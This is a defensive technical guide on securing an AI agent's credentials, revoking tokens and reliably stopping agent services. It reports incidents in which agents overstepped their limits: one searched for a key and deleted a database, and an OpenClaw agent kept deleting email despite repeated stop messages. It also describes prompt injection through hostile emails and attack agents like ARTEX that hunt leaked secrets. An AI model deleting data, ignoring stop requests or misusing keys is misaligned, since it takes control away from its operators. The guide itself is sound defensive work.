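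A file is slightly better because a command has to open it to read the key. But agents routinely open files, and one trying to solve a problem may search for a key, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Linux services have a further option, which systemd's documentation calls service credentials. When the service starts, systemd copies the key into a private directory, which it keeps in memory where possible, and removes the copy when the service stops. Only the service's own user can read it. The original on disk can stay encrypted, by default with a key that depends on both a file on the machine and its security chip, if it has one. Dana could encrypt her model provider key like this, as root:

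```sh
systemd-creds encrypt --name=modelkey modelkey.txt \
  /etc/credstore.encrypted/modelkey.cred
shred -u modelkey.txt
```

The service's unit then needs one more line:

```ini
LoadCredentialEncrypted=modelkey:/etc/credstore.encrypted/modelkey.cred
```

The related `SetCredential=` setting isn't suitable for secrets because it puts the value directly in the unit file, which every user on the machine can read. A service can't change its credentials while it runs, so Dana has to restart it after replacing a key, and a program that saves renewed refresh tokens has to write them somewhere else.

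Encryption doesn't hide the key from the agent, because systemd decrypts it before the service starts and any command that runs under the same account can read the decrypted key. This method works well for a program that Dana trusts, but it protects the key much less when an agent runs commands suggested by a model.

A secret manager is a separate server that stores keys, gives them to programs that identify themselves, and records each request. It makes keys easier to replace, because programs can fetch the new version from one place. But the agent still receives the key, and it needs another credential to log in to the manager. If that login opens the whole store, a misled agent could fetch keys for systems it has never used. Some secret managers can avoid giving the agent the key. Infisical, which makes one, describes a gateway that logs in to a database or server for the agent, while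 the agent connects to a local port without a password.

### Adding the key outside the agent's process

Anthropic recommends the same arrangement for agents in general. The agent sends a request without a credential to a proxy outside its sandbox. The proxy checks that the request is allowed, adds the credential, and forwards it to the service. The agent gets the answer but never has the credential, so it can't reveal it even if a hostile email tricks it into trying. The proxy can also record every request in a log that the agent can't edit.

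For the mailbox assistant, Dana can divide the work like this:

1. The mail fetcher runs under its own account and holds the mailbox tokens. It saves new messages in a folder that the assistant can read but not change.
2. A model proxy runs under another account and gets the model provider key through systemd.
3. The assistant sends its model requests to the proxy, which adds the key and refuses requests above a daily limit.
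4. Dana revokes the old model key and mailbox tokens, because copies may remain in the assistant's records, logs or backups.

A proxy can easily add the key to model requests, because many agent programs let the operator change the address they send them to. In Claude Code, the operator sets one environment variable, and the proxy then receives the requests unencrypted. Most other services expect an encrypted connection from the agent itself, which an ordinary proxy can only pass along without reading or changing it. The operator can make the proxy decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but must then install the proxy's security certificate in the agent's environment. Or the operator can give the agent a tool that passes its request to a program outside the sandbox, which makes the connection. Dana's mail fetcher works in a similar way.

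Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings. According to Anthropic, these include the standard web request function in Node.js, which runs OpenClaw, although Node.js versions from 24 onwards have an option to change this. A request that skips the proxy carries no key, so it can't use Dana's account, but it also isn't logged or checked against the proxy's list of permitted sites. To enforce that list, the operator has to block the agent's direct network access. Anthropic's example is a container with no network access except through a socket to the proxy. The socket has file permissions, so Dana can also choose which accounts can use the proxy, whereas any program on the host can usually connect to a local network port.

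Agent makers have started to build such proxies into their products. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sends model requests through a router that removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one. This covers only the model key, and OpenShell still passes other credentials into the sandbox when creating it. Docker keeps the secrets for its agent sandboxes in the host's keychain, and the operator separately approves which sites may receive them.

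A proxy prevents an agent from revealing a key but not from misusing it. If Dana's mail fetcher also accepted requests to delete messages, a hostile email could lead the assistant to empty the mailbox. An agent can also send private data to any site on the permitted list. Depending on the harm the operator wants to prevent, the proxy may need to check a request's contents as well as its destination. Railway's API, for instance, receives all operations at one web address and reads the operation's name from the request body. A proxy that checked only the address would have forwarded the PocketOS deletion, while one that read the body could have allowed only changes to domain names.

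If only a proxy had held the key at METR, the agent couldn't have revealed it. But the attacker had gained lasting access to the server, and might have been able to take the key from a proxy running there. If the proxy had been on another machine, the attacker could still have sent model requests through it from the hijacked server, but only within the proxy's limits and until METR disconnected that server.

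### Permissions that end with a subtask

An agent can keep even a narrow permission after it no longer needs it. For example, an agent that needs to send one email on Monday might still be able to send email on Thursday, when it reads a hostile message. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents. It tests PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and withdraws each extra permission when the subtask that needed it ends.

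In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a time limit to one file of a program and carry the change over to a second file:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It asks for the second file. PORTICO checks a contract, written in advance, that lists which extra permissions the task may need.
3. The contract includes the second file, so PORTICO gives the agent handles, which are temporary references that work only for that file and for particular operations.
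4. The agent edits the file through its handle, and PORTICO runs the test.
5. When the test passes, PORTICO cancels the handles and refuses any later attempt to use them.

Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, can end or renew a permission, so the model can't extend its access by claiming that it hasn't finished.

To measure the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them:

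| Test | PORTICO | Permissions never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the task | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late attempts to read the file again that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late writes that succeeded, in scripted runs | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Late file, Git and network actions that succeeded, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These results are clear-cut because a system that never withdraws a permission will accept it later, so the comparison mainly shows that PORTICO's withdrawal works in practice. In the live-model test, the researcher planted an instruction to reuse the old permission, so the figures don't show how often agents would do this on their own. The late-read result also comes from repeated runs of a few small, controlled tasks.

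Withdrawing permissions reduced the number of completed runs. On 37 coding tasks that often needed extra access, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Some of the failures occurred because permissions were too narrow or the agent had no way to request them. But every run under PORTICO stayed within the contract, compared with 92 per cent under the fixed list. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, every system tested, including one with no restrictions, finished the work without a forbidden action. This shows that PORTICO can work with real code, but not that it makes such work safer.

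The method also depends on a well-written contract and a trusted catalogue that correctly describes what each tool call does. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write and didn't test databases, browsers or online services. If the agent had the underlying token for an online service, cancelling a handle would protect little, because the agent could contact the service directly. The operator would need to keep the token in a proxy or revoke it when the subtask ends.

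### Permissions chosen from the task description

PORTICO needs a contract for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether software can choose the permissions from a written task description before the agent starts. Hostile text in an email or web page can't influence that choice, because it is made before the agent reads any of them.

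The study used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The first two layers kept a permission only if the department's role allowed it and the model predicted that the task needed it. A third layer removed dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allowed them.

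Noyan weighted each permission by risk and compared each setup with giving every agent all 15 permissions. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted total, and adding the task model raised this to 84.4 per cent. Roles alone therefore seem to leave agents with many permissions that a given task doesn't need. But the measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent.

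The task model left 21 per cent of the test tasks without at least one permission they needed, and adding the role limits raised this to 23 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model that saw only six examples, left 11 per cent without a needed permission but granted more unnecessary ones. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that the system should be used to block tasks only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, was at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

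The third layer made no difference when the task model was working. When Noyan bypassed the model, the layer removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the weighted permissions in three departments, but it also blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks. The study tested only honest tasks. Noyan expects the model to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description, but didn't measure how easily that would happen.

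An operator could still use such a model to log unnecessary permissions without blocking any tasks. The mailbox assistant has little need for it, because Dana knows the assistant's one job in advance and can issue a token that only allows reading mail. If she later wants the assistant to answer customers, it can write drafts in the reports folder. A separate program can hold the sending credential and send each draft only after she approves it.

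## How fast does a revoked token stop working?

A revoked token can stop working within seconds or stay usable for an hour or longer. The delay depends mainly on whether the service receiving the token checks with the issuer that it is still valid or relies on the expiry time written in the token. Someone also has to notice a problem before revoking the token, and that can take hours or weeks.

### Tokens that are checked and tokens that are trusted until they expire

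Dana's mail fetcher sends an access token with each request for new messages. At a large provider, one system (the issuer) creates the tokens, and a separate mail server accepts or rejects them.

Some providers use checked tokens, which are random strings that contain no information. The mail server sends the string to the issuer, which looks up which account it belongs to, what it permits and whether it is still valid. Once Dana revokes the token, the next lookup fails.

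Others use self-contained tokens, which list the account, the permissions and the expiry time, and carry the issuer's digital signature. The mail server can verify the signature and compare the expiry time with its own clock without contacting the issuer. If Dana revokes the token, nothing notifies the mail server, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes both designs and leaves the choice to the provider. Checked tokens are more work for the issuer, which has to keep a record of each one and answer queries about it. If the issuer breaks down, the mail server must either refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. Self-contained tokens avoid both problems but are harder to revoke.

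Short lifetimes make the second design safer, but not every provider or customer sets them. Microsoft's Azure storage service lets customers share files through signed web addresses and choose each address's permissions and lifetime. DZone describes one that Microsoft accidentally published on GitHub in July 2020. It gave anyone who found it access to 38 terabytes of data that Microsoft hadn't meant to share, and worked for nearly three years, until the security company Wiz reported it.

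An issuer can cancel self-contained tokens early by replacing its signing key, but this also cancels every other token signed with the old key. It can instead send the mail server messages identifying which tokens to refuse. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that no standard existed for such messages. The OpenID Foundation has since developed a family of standards called Shared Signals, which lets one service notify another that it has ended a session. This only helps if both services support it and the receiving service acts on the message.

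### Why revoking a refresh token can leave an access token alive

Dana's mail fetcher also holds a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token every hour. Under the 2013 standard, known as RFC 7009, a program revokes either kind of token like this:

1. The program sends the token to the issuer's revocation address over an encrypted connection and proves its own identity.
2. The issuer checks that it issued the token to that program.
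3. The issuer invalidates the token. This should take effect immediately, although some of the issuer's servers may learn of it later than others.
4. The issuer may also invalidate related tokens, depending on its policy.

The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. The result depends on what the issuer supports and which token Dana revokes:

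| Dana revokes | The issuer can revoke access tokens | The issuer can't revoke access tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The refresh token | Access tokens from the same grant of permission should stop working too | Nobody can get a new access token, but existing ones work until they expire |
| The access token | That token stops working, but the refresh token may survive | The issuer returns an error, and both tokens keep working |

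A thief who has the refresh token can use it to get a new access token after the old one is revoked, so Dana should revoke the refresh token first, and then the access token if the issuer allows it.

Dana also can't rely on the issuer's reply to confirm that she revoked the right token. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same success code for a token that the issuer has just revoked and for one that was never valid. If she misses the last character when copying the token, she'll get a success code and the real token will still work. If the reply is code 503, which means the service is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

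This procedure is mainly for programs to revoke tokens they no longer need, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it isn't generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens. In an emergency, Dana may not have a copy of the token or may not trust the host that holds it, so it's usually better to withdraw the mail fetcher's permission from the provider's account page on another computer. That should also revoke any refresh tokens issued under that permission, including any she has never seen.

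### How caching delays a revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, defines a standard way for the mail server to query the issuer about a checked token. The mail server identifies itself to the issuer and sends the token. The issuer reports whether the token is active and can add details such as its permissions and expiry time. For a revoked token, the issuer reports only that it isn't active and shouldn't give the reason.

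Asking about the token on every request slows the service down, so the mail server may cache the answer, keeping it for a while and reusing it. Suppose it keeps answers for 30 seconds and last asked about Dana's token at 10:00:00. If she revokes the token at 10:00:05, the mail server can still accept it until 10:00:30. Richer lets the provider decide how long answers are cached, but not past the token's expiry time. Services with very sensitive data can turn caching off and accept the extra traffic.

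The same query works for self-contained tokens, so a provider can combine the two designs. For example, it might check only the signature when a program reads a message, but query the issuer before letting the program delete a mailbox.

The agent's own software can add another delay. SC Media warns that many systems load an agent's permissions when a task starts and keep using them until it ends, even if someone withdraws them sooner. A long-lived connection can also cause a delay. If a mail server checks the token only when a program logs in, a program that stays connected all night may keep receiving mail after Dana revokes the token.

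### Finding the delay for each credential

Dana still has to add each service's delay to her credential list. The kind of credential suggests what to look for in the provider's documentation:

| Credential | How the service usually checks it | What can delay revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained access token | Verifies the signature and expiry time | The rest of the token's life |
| Checked access token | Asks the issuer | Cached answers and servers that haven't yet received the change |
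| Refresh token | The issuer checks it when someone asks for a new access token | Access tokens that the issuer has already handed out |
| API key, such as a model provider's | Looks it up in the provider's records | Cached records and servers that haven't yet received the change |
| Signed storage link | Verifies the signature and expiry time | The rest of its life, unless the owner replaces the signing key |

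Dana can also measure the delay. She creates a token for an empty test mailbox, saves it as a request header in `header.txt`, sets `TEST_URL` to the address that lists the messages, and runs this:

```sh
while sleep 1; do
  date -u +%T
  curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' -H @header.txt "$TEST_URL"
done
```

The loop prints the time and the provider's response code about once a second. A typical service returns 200 while it accepts the token and 401 once it rejects it. The revocation delay is the time between Dana's order and the last 200. She should keep the loop running after the first 401, because the next request may reach a server that hasn't yet received the revocation. For a self-contained token, she should start with a fresh one, since a token with two minutes left would soon expire on its own and make the delay look much shorter than it can be.

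### Adding up the exposure

The revocation delay is only part of the time a thief can use a stolen credential. The whole period is:

**exposure = time to detect + time to decide + propagation or cache time + remaining token life**

Detection is the time between the theft and someone noticing it. The decision includes finding the right credential and someone with the authority to revoke it. Propagation is the time the revocation order takes to reach all of the provider's servers. The last term is zero for a checked token, because the service refuses the token once the order has arrived and any cached answer has expired.

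The table shows how quickly three tokens stop working after revocation. It assumes that the thief has also copied the refresh token and gets a new access token just before Dana revokes it, and that the issuer's own servers receive the revocation order immediately.

| Time to detect and decide | 60-minute self-contained token | 5-minute self-contained token | Checked token, 30-second cache | Reduction from 60 to 5 minutes |
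|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, with an automatic alarm | 1 h 3 min | 8 min | 3.5 min | 87% |
| 40 minutes, during office hours | 1 h 40 min | 45 min | 40.5 min | 55% |
| 10.5 hours, overnight | 11 h 30 min | 10 h 35 min | 10 h 30.5 min | 8% |
| 3 weeks, as at METR | 3 weeks and 1 h | 3 weeks and 5 min | 3 weeks and 30 s | 0.2% |

The shorter token cuts the exposure by 55 minutes in every row. That at least halves it if Dana detects the theft and decides what to do within 50 minutes, but makes hardly any difference if she only finds out the next morning. In that case, an alert that wakes someone up would help far more.

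The table shows the worst case. If a thief renews the token on a regular schedule, it will have about half its life left, on average, when Dana acts. That is about 30 minutes for the longer token and 2.5 minutes for the shorter one.

A thief who has only the access token loses access when it expires, even if nobody notices the theft. A thief can easily get the access token alone, because a program sends it with every request and it may end up in a log, while the refresh token goes only to the issuer. In the overnight case, the exposure falls from more than ten hours to at most 60 minutes or 5 minutes, depending on the token.

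Short access token lifetimes therefore help most when the refresh token is stored somewhere safer. In Dana's setup, the mail fetcher holds both tokens under one account, so anyone who takes over that account gets both. If another program held the refresh token under its own account and gave the fetcher only access tokens, someone who stole the fetcher's files would get only short-lived tokens.

Shorter tokens also have drawbacks. A program with a five-minute token has to renew it at least 288 times a day, instead of 24 with a one-hour token, and it stops working if the issuer is unavailable for more than a few minutes.

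A plain API key often has neither an expiry date nor a refresh token, so it works until someone revokes it.

### How fast attackers use stolen credentials

ARTEX is an open-source program for testing a system's security by attacking it. The user sets a goal, and language-model agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and by November Microsoft had seen several state-sponsored and criminal groups use it. Microsoft says ARTEX relies on existing attack techniques but can try them faster than a person would.

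In early November, Microsoft described an agent that searched public GitHub files for application passwords. Five minutes after starting, it was taking data from a company's Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret manager. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article in Help Net Security by the security company GitGuardian, adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, and that the agent was using the right one about 28 seconds later.

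GitGuardian treats this as an ARTEX case, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes it only to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from one observed case and aren't an average. The other well-known figure is slower, with Microsoft and the FBI both reporting attacks that went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

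In the table above, only the checked token with an automatic alarm gives an exposure of less than five minutes. The attacker's five minutes include the search for the password, so using it after finding it takes even less time. Revocation can limit how much an attacker takes, but it will probably come too late to stop the first few requests. The operator can limit what those requests do only by restricting the credential's permissions in advance.

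GitGuardian also tested how quickly an agent finds leaked secrets. It hid nine credentials in the settings files, side branches and old file versions of a simulated GitHub repository. It then gave the repository to a version of ARTEX with no special tool for finding secrets. The agent began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention them, and found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated. One of the eight was a key deleted in the very next version. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show how quickly it could have exploited them.

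Deleting a leaked key from a file therefore isn't enough, because the old version of the file still contains it. If the mailbox assistant writes a key into a shared repository, Dana has to revoke the key as well as delete it.

Attackers also target keys for AI models. According to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an ARTEX campaign that stole such keys and used them to pay for further searches for credentials.

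### When nobody revokes the key

Many leaked keys stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had found on GitHub and confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and some of the keys may protect very little. But the keys that still worked had gone more than three years without being revoked, so making their tokens expire an hour sooner or later after revocation would not have mattered.

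A company can fail to replace a stolen credential even when it knows about the theft. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that attackers stole secrets from Microsoft's automated build system on GitHub in May 2026 and used them to publish malicious packages. The packages were soon taken down, but Microsoft seems not to have replaced the secrets. About a month later, apparently the same attackers used the secrets to plant malware in 73 of Microsoft's repositories. This account comes from outside researchers, and Microsoft has said only that it was investigating potentially malicious content.

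A program can revoke a credential faster than a person can. Dana's mail fetcher always connects from the same host, so a script could revoke its token whenever the provider's log shows a request from anywhere else. If the provider lets her restrict the token to that host's network address, the provider will refuse requests from other addresses without waiting for the script. Automated attacks may be easier to notice. By default, ARTEX makes bursts of requests and retries quickly, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed". The Centre expects future versions to be quieter.

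Automatic revocation can also interrupt legitimate work. For the mailbox assistant, a false alarm only delays the reports, so Dana can let the script act first and investigate afterwards. A company whose customers depend on its service can lose much more from one. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* recommends that such companies agree in advance on who decides and how to keep working while the connection is off.

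### What attackers left behind at ConnectWise's customers

An outside company may also hold tokens for its customers' accounts. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, to read data in its customers' Salesforce accounts until the companies revoked the tokens. A theft from ConnectWise in October 2026 was harder to contain, because the attackers used their access to create new credentials.

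ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies its customers' email, files and chats from Microsoft 365. Each customer has its own separate part of Microsoft's cloud, called a tenant, where an administrator gives the backup app broad permissions. The app signs in with its own credential, so no one has to enter a password or confirm the login on a phone. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) cites the security company Huntress, which found that one credential worked in every tenant that had approved the app.

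Help Net Security and ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* give enough times to reconstruct the response:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October, 06:13 to 08:34 | A script uses the stolen credential to sign in to one tenant after another, a few seconds apart |
| 16 October, about 17:00 | ConnectWise publishes its first warning |
| 17 October, 05:00 | ConnectWise shuts off Cloud Backup's access |
| 17 October, about 13:00 | ConnectWise takes two related services offline |

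The script finished in less than two and a half hours, more than 44 hours before ConnectWise shut off the service's access. ConnectWise had been investigating suspicious activity since 15 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, so only part of that delay was the time taken to detect the activity. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't have stopped the script, because it had the app's credential and could request new ones. The shut-off may still have prevented later attacks. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reports that ConnectWise saw no successful activity after 05:00 on 17 October in the environments it monitored.

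Reported victim counts differ because they measure different things. Huntress first confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants, then found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000, with more than 300 successes. Microsoft, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), says a group aligned with the Chinese state carried out the attack and used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft adds that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attackers took any data.

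In at least one tenant, the attackers also prepared a way to return. Hours before the main series of sign-ins, a second ConnectWise app gave itself the highest administrator role there. Within about five minutes, it added new credentials to two other apps that the customer trusted, one of them Huntress's. These credentials were valid until 2028 and separate from the stolen one, so they would have kept working after ConnectWise cancelled it. Huntress says it has since found and removed the rogue credential.

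ConnectWise couldn't do this clean-up for its customers. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that the company can't see inside customers' tenants, so it can't tell whether the attackers got into any particular one. ConnectWise warned that disabling its connections would prevent new sign-ins but "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant". We can't tell from this warning how long access tokens from earlier sign-ins kept working.

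Cutting off the supplier also stopped customers' backups, and they couldn't restore data while the service was offline. According to Eurasia Review, restoration began on 28 October, eleven days after the shut-off. Customers then had to approve a new version of the app and check that backups had resumed. The interruption left a gap in their backup history.

### Finding access that survives revocation

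After revoking a stolen credential, the operator has to find out what the thief could have created with it. ConnectWise and Huntress gave customers several checks that also apply to an agent's accounts:

- Save the sign-in and change records promptly, before they expire.
- Disable the affected app but don't delete it, so that its settings remain available for investigation.
- List every credential that anyone has added to any app since shortly before the first suspicious sign-in.
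- Review new administrator roles and new permissions for outside apps.
- Look for rules that forward mail or give another account access to a mailbox.

Forwarding rules are particularly easy to overlook because they keep working without a token. If a thief could use the mail fetcher's token to add a rule, the provider would keep sending the thief copies of the team's mail even after Dana had revoked every credential on her list, closed the account's sessions, replaced the tokens and rebuilt the host.

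The token that Dana chose for the mail fetcher can only read messages, so it can't create a forwarding rule or another credential. Microsoft (2026) describes how a group it calls Storm-2949 took over several user accounts and tried to add its own credential to an app, which would have let it return after the company recovered those accounts. The attempt failed because the group, like the mail fetcher's token, lacked the necessary permissions.

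## How do you stop the agent so that it stays stopped?

To stop an agent service reliably, the operator has to make the operating system end all of the service's processes and then prevent anything from restarting them. Telling the agent to stop in a chat isn't enough, because the message may only be more text for the model to interpret.

### Why Summer Yue had to run to her computer

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. Yue writes that the agent lost her instruction during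 compaction.

Yue's screenshots show four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. She asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it didn't stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

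This account comes from Yue alone, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) words it cautiously. The lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting email, but not why it continued after she objected. The screenshots don't show whether the model read her messages and carried on or whether the messages were waiting in a queue. In either case, her messages could stop the agent only if it read and acted on them, while killing the processes didn't depend on its response.

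OpenClaw's own code also recognises certain stop phrases, and version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). A phrase works only if it is the whole message, and someone watching their email disappear may not remember the right one.

The owner can also ask OpenClaw in a chat to shut down the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop" means only that the gateway has prepared to stop. It still has to finish or cancel its current work, and if systemd then rejects the stop request, the gateway can start again in the same process. The owner should therefore check the result with `openclaw gateway status` in a separate terminal.

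### What happens when systemd stops a service

When Dana runs `systemctl stop mailagent`, systemd ends the mailbox assistant in four steps:

1. It runs any commands listed under `ExecStop=`. Dana's unit has none.
2. It sends SIGTERM, the termination signal, to every process in the service. A program can catch this signal, save its work and exit.
3. It waits for the time set by `TimeoutStopSec=`, which is 90 seconds on many systems if the unit doesn't set it.
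4. It sends SIGKILL, the kill signal, to any process still running. A program can't catch or ignore SIGKILL.

systemd finds these processes through the service's control group, a kernel feature that keeps related processes together. A new process joins the control group of the process that started it, and an ordinary account normally can't move it out. This matters for an agent because its commands run as separate processes. If a shell command is deleting email in a loop, ending only the main process could leave the loop running.

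The `KillMode=` setting controls which processes systemd ends when it stops a unit. The default, `control-group`, ends all of the unit's processes. With `process`, systemd ends only the main one, and with `none` it runs the stop commands but ends no processes itself. The manual advises against both. Dana's unit uses the default.

An agent that ignores SIGTERM can keep working until the stop timeout expires. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, so Dana adds `TimeoutStopSec=10` to her unit. She should also avoid `Type=notify`, because services of that type can extend the timeout.

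The system log shows whether the service stopped cleanly. According to Copes, in *Reliability and resources*, "Deactivated successfully" means that it did, while "stop-sigterm timed out" means that systemd had to use SIGKILL. He recommends fixing a program that doesn't respond to SIGTERM instead of giving it more time.

Killing the main process by hand is less reliable. If Dana runs `kill -9` on it, systemd treats this as a crash, and `Restart=on-failure` restarts the assistant after a tenth of a second. OpenClaw's sample unit uses `Restart=always`, which restarts the gateway after five seconds even if it exits normally. systemd doesn't apply either rule after `systemctl stop`.

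### Stop, disable and mask

`systemctl stop` stops the service, but it can start again at the next boot or when another unit triggers it. `systemctl disable` removes the links that start the service at boot. It doesn't stop a running service, and an administrator or another program can still start it. `systemctl mask` links the service's name to `/dev/null`, so every attempt to start it fails.

Masking wouldn't work on Dana's unit as she installed it. systemd's *systemctl(1)* explains that the command has to create its link in `/etc/systemd/system`, and it fails if a file with the same name is already there. Dana's file is in that folder, like most units that administrators write themselves. She can move it in advance to another folder that systemd searches:

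```sh
install -d /usr/local/lib/systemd/system
mv /etc/systemd/system/mailagent.service /usr/local/lib/systemd/system/
systemctl daemon-reload
systemctl reenable mailagent
```

She also has to add the new location to her list of hashes. In an emergency, `systemctl mask --now mailagent` then stops the assistant and prevents it from starting until she unmasks it.

For OpenClaw's default user unit, these commands need the `--user` option. The mask is then a link in the operator's home directory, so an agent running under the operator's login could remove it. OpenClaw leaves masks in place and won't update a masked service. The `openclaw gateway stop` command doesn't prevent the gateway from starting at the next login or boot, except on macOS with `--disable` added. An emergency script also needs `--force`, because OpenClaw otherwise rejects the stop command when nobody is at the terminal.

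### The equivalents in Docker and Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines. Each running copy of a program is a pod, and a deployment sets how many pods there should be. If the operator deletes one of these pods, Kubernetes creates another. To stop the agent, the operator has to set the deployment's number of pods to zero.

| Action | systemd | Docker | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
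| Stop now | `systemctl stop mailagent` | `docker stop mailagent` | `kubectl scale deployment/mailagent --replicas=0` |
| Usual wait before SIGKILL | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Prevent automatic starts | `systemctl disable mailagent` | `docker update --restart=no mailagent` | Keep the number at zero |
| Prevent manual starts too | `systemctl mask mailagent` | `docker rm mailagent` | `kubectl delete deployment mailagent` |

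If a container's restart policy is `always`, Docker starts it again when Docker itself restarts, for instance after a reboot, even if someone had stopped the container. The `unless-stopped` policy leaves it stopped.

In Kubernetes, a tool that keeps the cluster in line with a stored configuration may raise the number of pods again after the operator lowers it, so the operator has to change the stored configuration too. Force-deleting a pod is also risky if its machine has stopped responding, because Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without confirming that its processes have ended.

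Running `docker rm` or scaling a deployment to zero deletes any files the agent wrote inside the container. An operator who may need those files should copy them first.

### What keeps running or comes back

After stopping the assistant, Dana can run `pgrep -a -u mailagent` to list every process still running under its account, including any outside the control group. If any remain, she can kill them all with `pkill -KILL -u mailagent` without affecting anyone else's work. If the assistant ran under her own login, killing every process under that account would also end her sessions.

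An empty list covers only one account on one machine. These other routes need their own checks:

| What may continue | Why stopping the service may not end it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The service itself | A restart policy or a boot link starts it again | `systemctl is-active mailagent` after a minute, and again after a reboot |
| Timers and cron jobs | systemd or cron starts them separately | `systemctl list-timers --all`, `crontab -l -u mailagent`, and the files in `/etc/cron.d` |
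| Containers the agent started | They belong to Docker, outside the agent's control group | `docker ps`, including each container's start time |
| Paired remote machines | Each runs its own processes | Log in to each one and list the agent's processes there |
| Sub-agents | Some run on other hosts or as separate services | Look in the model provider's usage log for requests made after the stop |
| Queued messages | The mailbox or chat service keeps them | Read what is waiting before starting the agent again |
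| Jobs handed to other services | The other service carries them out | Look through its list of scheduled jobs and its activity log |

Dana's unit already blocks some of these routes. The `crontab` command needs setuid or a similar privilege to save a job, so it fails under `NoNewPrivileges=yes`. The assistant also has no access to Docker. An agent running as a user unit has more ways to leave something behind, because it can use the user's systemd process to start another service in a separate control group. An operator can find those services with `systemctl --user list-units`.

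Queued messages can cause the same problem again. If the problem came from a hostile email that is still marked unread, then when Dana turns the assistant back on, it will read that email again.

The last kind of job can only be cancelled where it runs. If an agent has scheduled a Friday email through the mail provider, the provider will send it even if the agent's host no longer exists.

### Pausing, disconnecting, stopping or destroying the host

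GitHub advises operators to weigh these choices because some containment measures are more disruptive or destructive than others (GitHub's *Responding to security incidents*).

The gentlest option is to pause the agent. `systemctl freeze mailagent` suspends every process in its control group, and `thaw` lets them continue. Their memory stays intact for investigation, and a false alarm interrupts the agent for only a few minutes. But freezing works only on hosts that use the newer version of Linux's control groups, and it has no effect on requests that other services have already received. If you then stop the frozen agent, systemd thaws its processes first, so it can run again until the unit's stop timeout expires.

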